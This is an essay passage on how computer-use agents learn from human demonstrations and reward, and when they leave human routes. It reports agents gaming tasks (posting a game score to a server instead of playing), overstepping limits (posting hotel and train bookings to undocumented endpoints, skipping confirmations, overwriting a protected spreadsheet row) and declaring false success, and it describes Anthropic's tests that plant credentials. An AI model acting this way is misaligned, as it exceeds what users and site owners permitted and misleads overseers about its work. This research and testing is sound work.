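The proof compares whole trajectories. An agent can lose reward only on attempts where it departs from the demonstrator at some point, and minimising the logarithmic loss limits the probability of a departure anywhere in the attempt. The error rate per step must therefore be lower on long tasks than on short ones, so a fixed 99% accuracy per step is the wrong assumption under these conditions. Foster and colleagues also cloned policies for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game at various lengths, and the shortfall in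 reward did not grow with length. The demonstrators in those experiments were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which behave more consistently than people.

A computer-use agent usually meets three of the conditions: developers train it with the logarithmic loss, it is a single network, and its tasks are scored as done or not done. It is doubtful that the network can represent the demonstrator's behaviour, which is also a condition. An employee may leave column D alone because of a phone call that morning, and a policy that sees only screenshots can't reliably reproduce that choice. Foster and colleagues give guarantees for this kind of mismatch but leave a thorough study of it to later work.

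When the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the shortfall can shrink with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes about four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. This slower rate depends on how much the varying choices change the expected reward. If twelve employees used Paste Special and eight retyped, but both methods always worked, the variation would not add to the shortfall. The need for more recordings comes from occasional serious slips.

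### Learning the wrong cause

An agent can also predict people's actions accurately from cues that didn't cause them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a cloned policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, that policy fails to brake, because the light comes on only after braking starts. When the dashboard is covered, the same network has to respond to pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

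They also reproduce results from an earlier driving study set in the video game GTA V. Its researchers trained identical networks with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
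| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, but the network with the history drove worse on all three measures, even though it predicted the demonstrator better. De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the same pattern in the game Pong by printing the previous action in a corner of the screen. The policy that could see it had a lower error on unseen demonstrations but scored fewer points. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as a specific but widespread form of the confusion, in which a policy that sees the past can simply repeat the last action because people usually go on doing what they were just doing.

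Recordings of computer use can also reveal the action that the agent is supposed to predict. *UI-Mate* reports that a screenshot taken just before a click may already show the cursor on the button, or the button highlighted. An agent trained on such screenshots could learn to click wherever the cursor is, which is useless when it has to move the cursor itself. To prevent this, *UI-Mate* replaces the affected screenshots with slightly earlier ones.

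That repair works when somebody knows which clue is misleading. De Haan and colleagues propose a more general method. They train one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, so each guess about what the expert was responding to gives a different policy. They then either ask the expert about states where these policies disagree, or run the policies and favour those that earn more reward. The second option uses task success to choose between explanations of the expert's behaviour that the recordings alone could not distinguish.

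This is a reason not to measure behavioural fidelity by how well an agent predicts held-back recordings. The driver with the brake light scores highly on that test, although it responds to a cue no human driver uses.

### Imitators that surpass their demonstrators

So far, imperfect copying has made the agent worse than the people it learned from. It can also make the agent better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model to play chess by predicting moves in game transcripts, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They proved that one way to get this effect is low-temperature sampling, which shifts probability towards the actions the model already considers most likely. With temperature $k$, the policy becomes

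$$\pi_k(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/k}}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)^{1/k}}$$

At $k = 1$ nothing changes, and as $k$ approaches 0 the policy always takes its most likely action.

Suppose a task has 50 steps, each employee gets each step right 98% of the time, and different people make mistakes at different steps. An employee then completes the whole task without a mistake 36% of the time, and so does an agent that reproduces the employees' mixture of actions exactly. If each step has one wrong alternative, halving the agent's sampling temperature raises its accuracy per step from 98% to 99.96%, and its chance of completing the task without a mistake to 98%. Christiano's point that a direct imitator cannot outperform its expert applies to an agent that copies the employees exactly, including their mistakes.

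This kind of improvement needs no reward and doesn't lead the agent to do the task in an inhuman way, because every step it takes is the one most employees took. But the agent no longer reproduces the variety in their behaviour, so it is a worse imitator as measured by the cloning loss. The improvement also removes only the mistakes that most employees don't make. If most employees forget to paste the results as plain values, the agent will omit that step more consistently than they do.

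Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this averaging "skill denoising" and describe two other ways a model can outperform the experts it learned from. In skill selection, the model draws on whichever expert is good at the case, and in skill generalisation it goes beyond what any one expert knew. They studied all three with simulated experts who each knew part of a body of facts, and found that the diversity of the data matters. This is a reason for the company to record twenty employees with different strengths rather than its best employee twenty times.

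### Rewarding only the end state

Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem of unfamiliar screens, because the agent trains on the states it reaches by itself. But a reward that depends only on the end state is the same for every route to it, which is what developers want. *UI-Mate* tests each program that scores a task by constructing a second legitimate way to complete the task, which the program must accept. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar precaution for an Alibaba agent that can use both the screen and typed shell commands. The system writes the agent's commands into the terminal's history, so that a scoring program that checks the history also gives credit for solutions by command.

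Training can still favour some routes over others, most simply through a discount. If the reward for a finished task is 1 and each step multiplies it by 0.99, then a route of 60 clicks earns

$$0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$$

while a route of two API calls earns $0.99^2 \approx 0.98$. The shorter route can win even when it is much less reliable. If clicking works 90% of the time, the two calls have the higher expected reward as long as they work slightly more than 50% of the time.

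Even without a discount, the agent's own mistakes can lead training to favour shorter routes. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step and cannot recover from a mistake will complete 60 clicks with probability 0.55 and two calls with probability 0.98. The compounding errors that make a cloned agent fail therefore push an agent trained on results towards a shorter route. Step limits have a similar effect, because a slow route may reach the limit before the task is done.

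Some developers charge for steps openly. Kim, Son and Oh (2026), in *IGG*, a study of agents that must uncover a hidden button before clicking it, use the reward

$$R = G + P - cT - E$$

Here $G$ rewards a click on the right target, $P$ rewards visible progress towards it, $c$ is a fixed penalty for each of the $T$ actions, and $E$ penalises errors such as wrong clicks or repeating an action that does nothing. The step penalty discourages aimless clicking, but in an office it would also discourage asking a file's owner before editing it, because asking takes a step. The formula penalises both as wasted effort unless the developer adds a term for restraint or a penalty for drifting away from human behaviour.

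### Why reward training starts from examples

An agent trained only by reward would have to stumble on a complete solution before it could learn anything, so developers have long begun with imitation. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) describes an OpenAI agent that learned to play Minecraft with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. Videos of people playing don't show which keys they pressed, so the researchers trained a model on a small labelled set to infer the key presses and mouse movements. They used it to label a huge collection of online videos, then trained the agent to imitate the players. After further training by imitation and reinforcement learning, the agent could do tasks that an agent could not learn from scratch by reinforcement learning.

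In the same year, *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (Humphreys et al., 2022) combined cloning and reinforcement learning on MiniWob++, a collection of small exercises in clicking, typing and filling in forms. Earlier researchers had tried the combination on such tasks but had not achieved high scores. Humphreys and colleagues found that these attempts had mainly lacked a large enough set of human recordings.

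Kim and colleagues show more precisely what examples contribute. They used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning for these agents, in which the current policy attempts the same task several times. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if it scored above the group's average and less likely if it scored below. If all the attempts score the same, the agent learns nothing from them. If an agent tries to drag something in only one attempt out of a thousand, the chance of any drag appearing in a group of eight attempts is about 0.8%, and that drag would still have to succeed.

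Dragging was one such missing action. Some of the tasks hide the target behind a movable object, such as a sticky note covering another. None of the three untrained models that Kim and colleagues checked dragged anything in the 120 tasks held back for testing. Qwen3-VL, an openly available model that reads images and text, solved none of the eight test tasks of this type, even when the instructions described the procedure. After the researchers trained it on example solutions, giving extra weight to rare actions, it dragged in seven of the eight tasks and solved four. Reinforcement learning then raised the number solved to five.

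Over all 120 tasks, the two stages together raised the success rate from 40.0% to 59.2%. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement when it started from a model trained on the examples without the extra weight. Solving one more task out of eight is weak evidence, but the difference between the two starting points is informative, and two other model families made similar overall gains, from 28.3% to 47.5% and from 35.0% to 52.5%. The model learned from the examples to take actions it hadn't been using, then learned through reinforcement learning when to use them.

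This limits how far reward training can take an agent from its examples, at least early on, since it strengthens what the policy already does occasionally. The agent in this study could only scroll, move the cursor, drag, wait and click, so it had no non-human method to strengthen. A language model that already writes Python may well write a script in one of its first eight attempts at filling the blanks, and reward training could then strengthen that approach.

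### Whom current agents copy

The examples no longer come mainly from people in every system. Developers who have published their methods use quite different mixtures:

| System | Where the examples come from | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCUA | Recordings of people | None |
| *UI-Mate* | Filtered runs by AI agents, with human recordings added | Yes, on the end state |
| *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* | Filtered runs by AI models, on tasks that AI models wrote | Yes, first on single actions, then on the end state |
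| Kim and colleagues | Solutions that a model drafted and people corrected | Yes, on the result, progress, length and errors |

UI-Mate adds human recordings because automatic collection favours tasks that current agents can already do. It keeps the people's actions unchanged, has another model write reasoning that might have led to each one, and trains the agent on both. The second stage of training optimises for task completion "rather than action imitation".

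For Qwen-UI-Agent, strong AI models write the tasks, set up the files and accounts, and judge the resulting runs step by step. The judge keeps useful parts even from failed runs, including those where the agent recovers from an error. This provides examples of recovery, which faultless recordings lack, without needing an expert available during training as DAgger does. For the final stage, the developers built about 10,000 tasks with programs that check the end state. People mostly supervise and step in when something needs revising.

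A newer use of human recordings is as instructions for a single job. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns one screen recording into a written description of each step and its apparent purpose, which a planner then follows on the live screen. No policy is trained on the recording. UI-Mate can follow a demonstration in a similar way. On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration of the same task raised its strict success rate from 17.2% to 35.4%, though these demonstrations were successful runs by a stronger agent. UI-Mate may skip or replace demonstrated steps when the live screen requires it, and the test still checks only the end state.

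These recipes make fidelity harder to define. If an agent learned from other agents' successful runs, closely matching those runs does not make it act like a person. It picks up human habits indirectly, through the text and images used to train the underlying models and through software designed for people. It may not learn, for example, an employee's reluctance to open a colleague's file.

### What changes after further training

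Language models offer the broadest evidence on whether training for usefulness makes a model less like people. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They measured the probability each model gave to the participants' responses. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions, which have been trained further to act as assistants.

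The post-trained version predicted people less well in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even as the base models became better at predicting people. Telling the model about the participant, such as their age or nationality, made almost no difference.

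Binz and colleagues found that models' favourite answers matched people's less often after post-training. Post-training must therefore have changed which answers the models prefer, because only making them more decided, as a lower temperature does, would have left their favourite answers the same. They also tested Centaur, a model trained further on human responses from an earlier, smaller collection. This training improved its predictions of people by 0.28 standard deviations, even in experiments unlike those it had trained on. Further training can therefore make a model more or less human-like, depending on what the training optimises.

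The study is limited as evidence about computer-use agents because its participants answered questions and pressed keys in experiments, and few were trying to get office work done. Post-training also usually includes imitation of written examples, so we can't attribute the drift to rewards alone.

For computer use, Alibaba's developers compared Qwen-UI-Agent before and after its final stage of reinforcement learning, in which a run earns 1 or 0 according to the end state. The share of actions on the screen rose by 6%, and the share of runs combining screen and commands rose by 10.6%, although one might expect this reward to favour commands as a shortcut. The agent also checked its work more, with the share of runs in which it changed something by command and then inspected the result on the screen rising from 40.2% to 52.4%. It less often declared success when it had failed.

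In one task, the agent had to add a chart to a file. The earlier version ran a script to count the charts and stopped when it found one, even though that chart was empty. The later version reopened the file and discovered that a copy of the application was still running and would overwrite the chart, so it closed that copy and checked again. In another task, the earlier version mistook a withdrawal for income because it read only the text extracted from a receipt, while the later version opened the image.

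The reward explains both this and the shortcuts. The published formula has no discount and no penalty for steps, so a check is worthwhile whenever it makes success more likely. With a discount of 0.99, a five-step check would reduce the reward by about 5%, and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time would benefit only if the check raised its success rate above about 84%. A developer's choice of discount can therefore affect whether an agent checks its work.

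A careful employee would also reopen a file to check it, so training on results can make an agent more human-like in some respects. But the developers compared the agent only with an earlier version of itself, and even after training it worked very differently from an ordinary employee. Typed commands made up 40.7% of the finished agent's actions on a standard set of desktop tasks and 55.1% on a harder set.

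An agent can act like a person in some ways but not in others. In one run, an agent had to score at least 100 in a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti, without using the browser's developer tools. It could not take a screenshot and decide on each jump in time, so it wrote a program that monitored the screen and pressed the keys. When the game switched to night colours and the program stopped recognising the obstacles, the agent rewrote it and reached a score of 156. The agent obeyed the ban and controlled the game only through the keyboard, as a person would, but it used a program to play instead of choosing each jump itself.

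## Routes open to software but not to people

The agent that played the dinosaur game used a program to press the keys, so the game still received ordinary keystrokes. Some routes bypass the keyboard too. *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a blog post by Steelman Labs, which builds screen-operating agents, describes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 working on a browser-game task. Instead of playing for a score, the agent set out to send the website a score of 150 directly. The screen has no button for that, but a programmer could do it. A route that is closed to ordinary users can therefore be open to other people, and whether the agent is allowed to take it is a separate question.

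### What lies beyond the screen, mouse and keyboard

Operating systems and browsers keep a text description of what is on the screen, known as the accessibility tree, mainly for screen readers. It lists each button, link and input field with its name and function. An agent can request the tree without changing anything on the screen. Blind people use the same description, so it is a human way of perceiving an interface, although most demonstrators did not use it. Benchmarks nevertheless treat it as an extra. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces official results on the revised OSWorld tasks, records whether each system had the tree and whether it could act by running code.

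A browser builds each web page from code that the website sends. An agent can read this code to find hidden text or the addresses where the page sends data, and it can also run its own commands inside the page. Somebody watching the screen would not see the agent reading, but might see a field change without a click when it runs a command. People can do the same with the developer tools in any major browser, but few outside web development open them.

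The Python script for B1:E30 could edit the file with openpyxl, a package for spreadsheets, without going through LibreOffice Calc. Anyone who can program could do this. If the spreadsheet is already open, its window keeps showing the blanks until somebody reloads the file. An agent that writes code leaves the human route only if the code edits the file directly instead of operating the cursor. Epoch AI explains that agents on OSWorld move the mouse by writing Python with a package called pyautogui.

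The command line takes typed instructions and returns text. A person watching sees the commands if a terminal window is open, and otherwise sees only their effects. People use the command line too. In one of Epoch AI's examples from OSWorld, a user asks for help closing a frozen LibreOffice Writer "from the command line". Some graphical programs also accept typed commands, as VS Code does for installing an extension.

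Calls to a documented API usually need a credential and return structured data. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of creating a one-hour meeting in Google Calendar. An agent using the API does this with one call, while an agent using the screen opens the calendar, fills in the fields and clicks to save. The same meeting appears either way, but only the steps taken on the screen are visible to the user. A person with the right credential could also send the call using a small program.

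Undocumented endpoints are addresses that a website's own pages use behind the scenes. When someone clicks a button to book a room, the page sends a request to one of these addresses. An agent that finds the address can send the request itself. Steelman Labs describes two cases from OSWorld 2.0, a newer and much longer set of tasks. To book a hotel suite, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran JavaScript in the page to read the site's source, found the internal address and posted the reservation there. To buy a train ticket, both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus skipped the website's pages and posted the order. A person watching might see nothing until a booking appeared in the account. A web developer with some patience could do the same.

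Sending the request directly also skips whatever the page does first, which might include warning that a rate is non-refundable or asking the user to confirm. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, the hotel task was to select a suite and stop before the user entered personal information. On the website, that point is a screen with empty fields, but an agent that sends requests has to work out for itself which request would go past it.

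Almost all of these routes are open to at least some people. Most are closed to someone who only knows how to use the application, and a few are impractical for anyone because of their scale, such as reading a site's entire code in seconds. The company's web developer might use several of them in a recorded demonstration, while an ordinary employee would use none.

### Offered, tolerated, unmentioned and forbidden

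Shortcuts can be sorted into four grades of permission. A shortcut is offered if whoever set up the agent supplied it for use. It is tolerated if nobody supplied it but the people in charge know that agents use it and accept the results. It is unmentioned if no one has considered it, and forbidden if a rule or instruction excludes it.

Developers now offer agents many shortcuts. Qwen-UI-Agent can click, run shell commands, call APIs and ask the user questions. In an example from the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, after a notification that a flight has been cancelled, the agent searches for alternatives through an API, asks the user for approval, rebooks through a phone app's screen, and updates the affected meeting on a desktop computer with both clicks and commands. The developer built the agent to take all of these steps, though only some of them look like a person's.

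OSWorld scores only the end state, so it allows agents to use methods beyond the tools it gives them. Epoch AI saw some models download code packages even though they had no tool for running code. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, installed openpyxl and another data package to put contact details from a set of documents into a table. It had only a mouse and keyboard, but could use them to open a terminal.

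Judging by the published descriptions, the booking requests fall into the unmentioned grade. The user asked for a booking without saying how to make it, and the website's owner built the address for the site's own pages. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) counts such behaviour as a safety concern. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, agents bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks. That is a large share, but less than the majority that Steelman Labs reports.

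The same script can be tolerated in one test and forbidden in another. To compare graphical and command-line interfaces fairly, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, told the screen agents not to run code and the command-line agents to use only the commands supplied for each application. An agent that edited a spreadsheet file with its own Python script would break these rules, but it would pass on OSWorld.

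"A person could not do this" and "this is not allowed" therefore sort the same actions differently:

| | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user could do it | Filling the blanks through the menus | Logging in as a colleague; downloading the answer file during a test |
| An ordinary user could not do it | Calling a fill-down tool that the developer supplied | Writing a game score to the server when the instruction is to play; editing the file by script in the test by Zhou and colleagues |

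OSWorld's tasks are public, and Epoch AI points out that an agent could find the target file online and download it, though Epoch knew of no case of this. A person with a browser could cheat in the same way. A developer who excluded every action beyond an ordinary user's abilities would therefore lose the fill-down tool without preventing the use of the borrowed login or downloaded answers.

Letting an agent work through the screen as a person does can make its permissions harder to enforce. Zhang and colleagues note that a service can set separate access controls and usage limits for each API operation. An agent using the screen can do whatever the logged-in person can, including delete things. If a company wants an agent to edit only one spreadsheet, an API credential restricted to that file may be safer than an employee's open session.

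The owners of the computer, the account and the website can also disagree about whether an agent may use a route. An employee may be happy for an agent to use an internal address while the website's terms forbid automated requests. Calling the route "allowed" is then ambiguous without saying who allowed it, and the agent's user may not have the authority to decide.

### When APIs clearly won

In 2024, the practical argument for shortcuts was that agents were bad at using websites. In *Beyond Browsing*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested three agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o on WebArena, a set of tasks on self-hosted websites including a shop, a forum, a map and GitLab, where programmers store and share code. The agent that browsed pages through the accessibility tree succeeded on 14.8% of tasks, the one that wrote code to call APIs on 29.2%, and the one that could do either at each step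 on 38.9%.

One task shows where the difference came from. The agent had to count the changes, or commits, that a user called SaptakS had made to a project. The browsing agent logged in, found the list and scrolled through other people's commits until it reached its limit of 15 steps, then answered that SaptakS had made none. The API agent used three lines of code to request all the commits, read the reply and count those by SaptakS.

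The API agent's advantage over browsing depended on what each site's API covered. GitLab's API had 988 operations, and the API agent succeeded on 43.9% of tasks, against 12.8% for browsing. The forum's API had 18 undocumented operations, and the API agent succeeded on 9.4% of tasks, against 10.4% for browsing. After Song and colleagues wrote 13 more operations for the forum, including one for voting on posts, the API agent's score rose to 18.9%. For sites without good documentation, they searched the site's code for usable calls and had GPT-4o write instructions for them, so the agent received undocumented endpoints as tools and did not have to find them itself.

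Half of a sample of 100 tasks still could not be solved through the APIs alone. One task was to delete all negative reviews of a product. The APIs had no operation for reviews, and browsing alone took too many steps. The agent with both options used the API to find the product's page, then deleted the reviews there by clicking. It combined the two methods in 77.7% of all tasks.

These results are now out of date, because later agents learned to locate and click things in screenshots, which changed the comparison. The browsing agent worked from text that GPT-4o handled poorly and was allowed few steps, so its 14.8% is weak evidence of how well agents can use screens in general.

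### How much of a screen test needs the screen

OSWorld gives agents 361 tasks on a computer running Ubuntu Linux, with applications such as LibreOffice, Chrome and the image editor GIMP. The median task takes six clicks, text entries or key presses. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design.

One of Epoch AI's reviewers went through every task, and a second checked a random sample. They found that about 15% need only a terminal. In a further 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended GUI work, especially in spreadsheet tasks. A rising score could therefore reflect better scripting as well as better use of the GUI. At the time of the review, top scores were almost 70%, and systems that could run code scored considerably higher than those that used only the GUI.

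*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026), a blog post from May, tested how far the command line alone could go. It put two coding agents inside the OSWorld machines, gave them the ordinary instructions and added no special means of controlling the screen. The same two models had also been tested as screen agents:

| Model | Through the screen | Through the command line | Command line, after an audit |
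|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 54.0% | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.0% | 49.9% | 68.5% |

The audit added about 18 points to each command-line score, cutting the screen's lead from 25 or 28 points to 7 or 10. But the screen scores had no matching audit, so the corrected gap is not a fair comparison and might be wider if an audit raised those scores too.

Even the lower command-line scores exceed 45%, the share of tasks that Epoch AI identified as needing little or no screen use. A capable coding agent evidently finds routes that a reviewer reading the task would not expect. Many things that people change through a menu, such as a browser setting, can also be changed by editing a file. The review had found that systems with code were ahead, but by May 2026 the screen agents had overtaken them.

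### Matched tests of screens and commands

Zhou and colleagues built a matched test because different agents are hard to compare when their tasks also differ. The test has 440 tasks across 18 desktop applications, and in each task the screen agent and the command-line agent have the same goal, starting state and final check. If an instruction described clicks, the researchers rewrote it to describe only the outcome. The command-line agents used a ready-made set of commands for each application, known as skills.

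The best screen agent, running GPT-5.4, passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, running the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. With GPT-5.4 on both sides the gap was much larger, 59.1% against 24.3%. The averages hide differences between kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Screen, GPT-5.4 | Commands, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | 88.2% | 35.3% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% |
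| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% |
| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% |
| 3D design | 46.9% | 67.3% |
| Game development | 84.2% | 100.0% |

The commands caused much of the weakness. The original skills could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks, whatever the agent did. When Zhou and colleagues added missing operations, the success rate rose to 69.3%, above the best screen agent. But they had used the tests to find what was missing, so they treat this as an upper bound rather than a score an agent could have achieved unaided. Gaps remained for spreadsheets and the web.

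Of the 80 command-line failures examined, 93.8% came from skills that lacked an operation or did not behave as described. In the 80 screen-agent failures, the agent lost its way in a sequence of steps (61.3%) or could not find the right control (38.7%). Some command-line failures involve details that the application fills in unnoticed when a person uses its menus. When a person adds an object through a menu, for example, the application gives it a default name and identifier. An agent that creates the object by command may have to supply these itself, and a plausible guess can be wrong.

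Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, made a narrower comparison in November. They built software for four tasks normally given to robotics or vision systems: finding a place in a 3D building, reaching a destination with the help of a guide, marking an object in a 3D scan, and marking objects in a video. For each they ran an agent once through a GUI and once through a text API, with the same model from Google's Gemini Flash series and the same underlying operations. The scores, on a different measure for each task, were:

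| Task | GUI | API |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a place in a building | 85.2 | 83.9 |
| Navigating with a guide | 63.4 | 67.4 |
| Marking an object in a 3D scan | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| Marking objects in a video | 94.6 | 95.8 |

None of this is office work, so the result does not transfer directly to spreadsheets. The comparison is still useful because the API offered the same operations as the buttons and skipped no steps, so it measures only what an agent loses by having to look and click. That loss was small or nil. The API in *Beyond Browsing*, by contrast, replaced pages of scrolling with one request. An agent that clicks better can make up the first loss, but it still has to scroll through a list of a thousand commits.

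### Whether the case for shortcuts is shrinking

An agent that can use only the screen probably gives up much less in success rate than it did in 2024, at least on short tasks. By August 2026, Yutori's copy of the leaderboard listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% without the accessibility tree or code, compared with 90.2% for the best system of any kind.

Time and money are another matter. In the matched test, the best command-line agent took 188 seconds per task and the best screen agent 456. *OSWorld 2.0* compares agents on 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Claude Opus 4.7 divided its effort evenly, with about 37% on these and 37% on the screen. In the main runs where both could send several actions at once, they compared as follows:

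| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks fully completed | 13.0% | 18.2% |
| Average partial score | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| Tool calls per task | 150 | 597 |
| Tokens (pieces of text) written per task | 37,000 | 150,000 |
| Cost per task | about $25.50 | about $33.60 |

The agent that relied on code made equal progress with a quarter of the calls and text, but finished fewer tasks. The models differ in other ways too, so these differences can't all be attributed to the route. Individual runs show one way code can go wrong. In a purchasing task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row when it should have added new ones. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed an approval. In a presentation task that called for the program's own Morph effect, GPT-5.5 rendered the animation as a series of frames. The result may look right when played, but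 a colleague can't edit it in the usual way.

Steelman Labs argues that agents take these routes because they are poor at using interfaces. Working out a site's internal API is harder than clicking its button, so an agent that was good at clicking would use the button. The company sells training in interface use, but it has a point about interfaces that move. In the hotel task, a pop-up drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent that works from screenshots can't, because the close button has moved by the time it clicks.

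The argument is a weaker explanation for static pages and ordinary files. GPT-5.5 could click competently, scoring 78.7% on OSWorld through the screen, yet it still did most of its work on the longer tasks through code. When one request replaces a hundred clicks, code remains attractive however well an agent clicks. Screen agents are getting faster, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulated running times on OSWorld 2.0 of roughly 40 minutes per task for the company's new model, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model also scored higher.

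Scores on the long tasks have risen quickly. In June 2026 the best agent completed 20.6% of them. The highest figure on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard in early December was 44.3%. The partial score in the table gives credit for each requirement that the agent meets, and an agent can meet most of them without finishing the task:

| Agent | Fully completed | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
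| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, best entry |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, another entry at the same effort |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's own run, with modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.3% | 69.6% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI's own run, on tasks that need no internet |
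| Gemini 4 Argon | Not listed | 69.2% | Google's own run on the same subset, best of three |

Steel.dev, which collected the figures for Fable, Astra and Gemini, warns that the benchmark's releases differ in their tasks and grading. Two entries for the same model are 13 points apart, so the ranking of the leading agents is unreliable. The scores show that agents have improved at long office tasks, but they don't separate work done on the screen from work done by code, so they can't show which routes produced the improvement. Nobody has yet published a matched comparison of the two routes on tasks of this length.

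### Limiting an agent to human means

Some developers have deliberately blocked the shortcuts. The best-known attempt is AlphaStar, a system that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar learned first from recordings of human games and then by playing against versions of itself. In matches that DeepMind made public in January 2019, it beat each of two professional players, known as TLO and MaNa, by five games to none.

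A human StarCraft player sees only part of the map at a time and must move the camera to look elsewhere. In those ten games, AlphaStar received information about everything visible to its side across the whole map at once. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live match. That was one game against a version with less training, so it does not show how much the wider view had helped.

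The other dispute was about speed. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than its opponents. Critics, including Aleksi Pietikäinen in a widely read analysis, replied that the average was the wrong measure. Professionals click the same spot again and again out of habit, which inflates their count, while AlphaStar could save its actions for a battle and make each one precisely. DeepMind's researchers said they had capped it at a rate of 600 per minute over any five seconds. That allows

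$$600 \times \frac{5}{60} = 50$$

actions in five seconds, and an agent that spends all 50 in two seconds is acting at a rate of 1,500 per minute. Pietikäinen also suspected that AlphaStar had picked up the useless clicking from its human recordings. If so, a stricter cap would have left it too few actions for playing well. Copying people's manner had made it harder to hold the agent to a human pace.

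In the version described in *Nature* later that year, DeepMind required AlphaStar to use the camera and limited it to 22 actions in any five seconds. A professional player had approved these limits. This version reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. However, one of these actions could count as up to three on the game's own counter, so the cap still allowed almost 800 per minute by that measure. AlphaStar also received a list of units and their properties instead of having to recognise them in a picture, and it never misclicked.

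The limits were meant to make the contest fair, so that a win would show better strategy rather than greater speed. Office work isn't a contest. If an agent can fill B1:E30 in a fifth of a second, slowing it to an employee's pace doesn't make the spreadsheet any better.

DeepMind's SIMA agents have human controls for a more practical reason. The first version, from 2024, played commercial video games with a keyboard and mouse, using only an instruction and the picture on the screen. It had no access to a game's source code or a special API. DeepMind trained it by behavioural cloning on recordings of people, and it could reproduce their actions directly because it had the same controls. SIMA 2, released in 2025 and using Google's Gemini model, kept this arrangement. Such an agent can try a game it has never seen without the game's developer having to connect it first.

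Aggarwal and Welleck make the same choice when they give robotics tasks a screen with buttons. So does Steelman Labs, which holds that an agent must be able to use any interface a person can. Both treat the means people use as the minimum an agent should be able to handle, whereas AlphaStar's limits capped what it was allowed to do. A developer can easily want either requirement without the other.

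Limiting an agent to a keyboard and mouse restricts its options more in a game than in an office. A commercial game rarely gives the player a terminal, so an agent with the player's controls has roughly the player's choices. A desktop computer has a terminal, a browser with developer tools and often a programming language, all of which an agent can operate with a keyboard. To keep an office agent to the routes its demonstrators took, a developer would also have to remove or block those programs, and even then the agent could type a colleague's password.

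## What agents do when the human route is blocked

An office agent with only a keyboard and mouse can still type a colleague's password, and it is most likely to try when the ordinary way of doing the task fails. Recordings of people are little help here, because if all twenty employees filled in their blanks without trouble, none of them had to decide what to do about a locked file. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tests this situation by giving agents tasks that nobody could complete in the way the user asked.

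### A task with its intended route removed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 introduced the test in February. A system card describes a new model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. Each task runs in a container, which works like a separate computer. The researchers edited the container so that the intended solution no longer worked. They also planted an opportunity that the user would obviously not want the agent to take, such as a hidden API endpoint or credentials for getting past a login page. Then they examined how the agent dealt with the obstacle.

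The spreadsheet task could become a test of this kind. Suppose the user asks the agent to fill the blanks in B1:E30, but the agent's account can only read the file, and a note on the desktop contains a colleague's password. The agent could explain that it can't edit the file and ask what to do. It could log in with the password, which is the opportunity the researchers planted. Or it could find a workaround they had not planted, such as filling the blanks in a copy of the file and reporting the job as finished.

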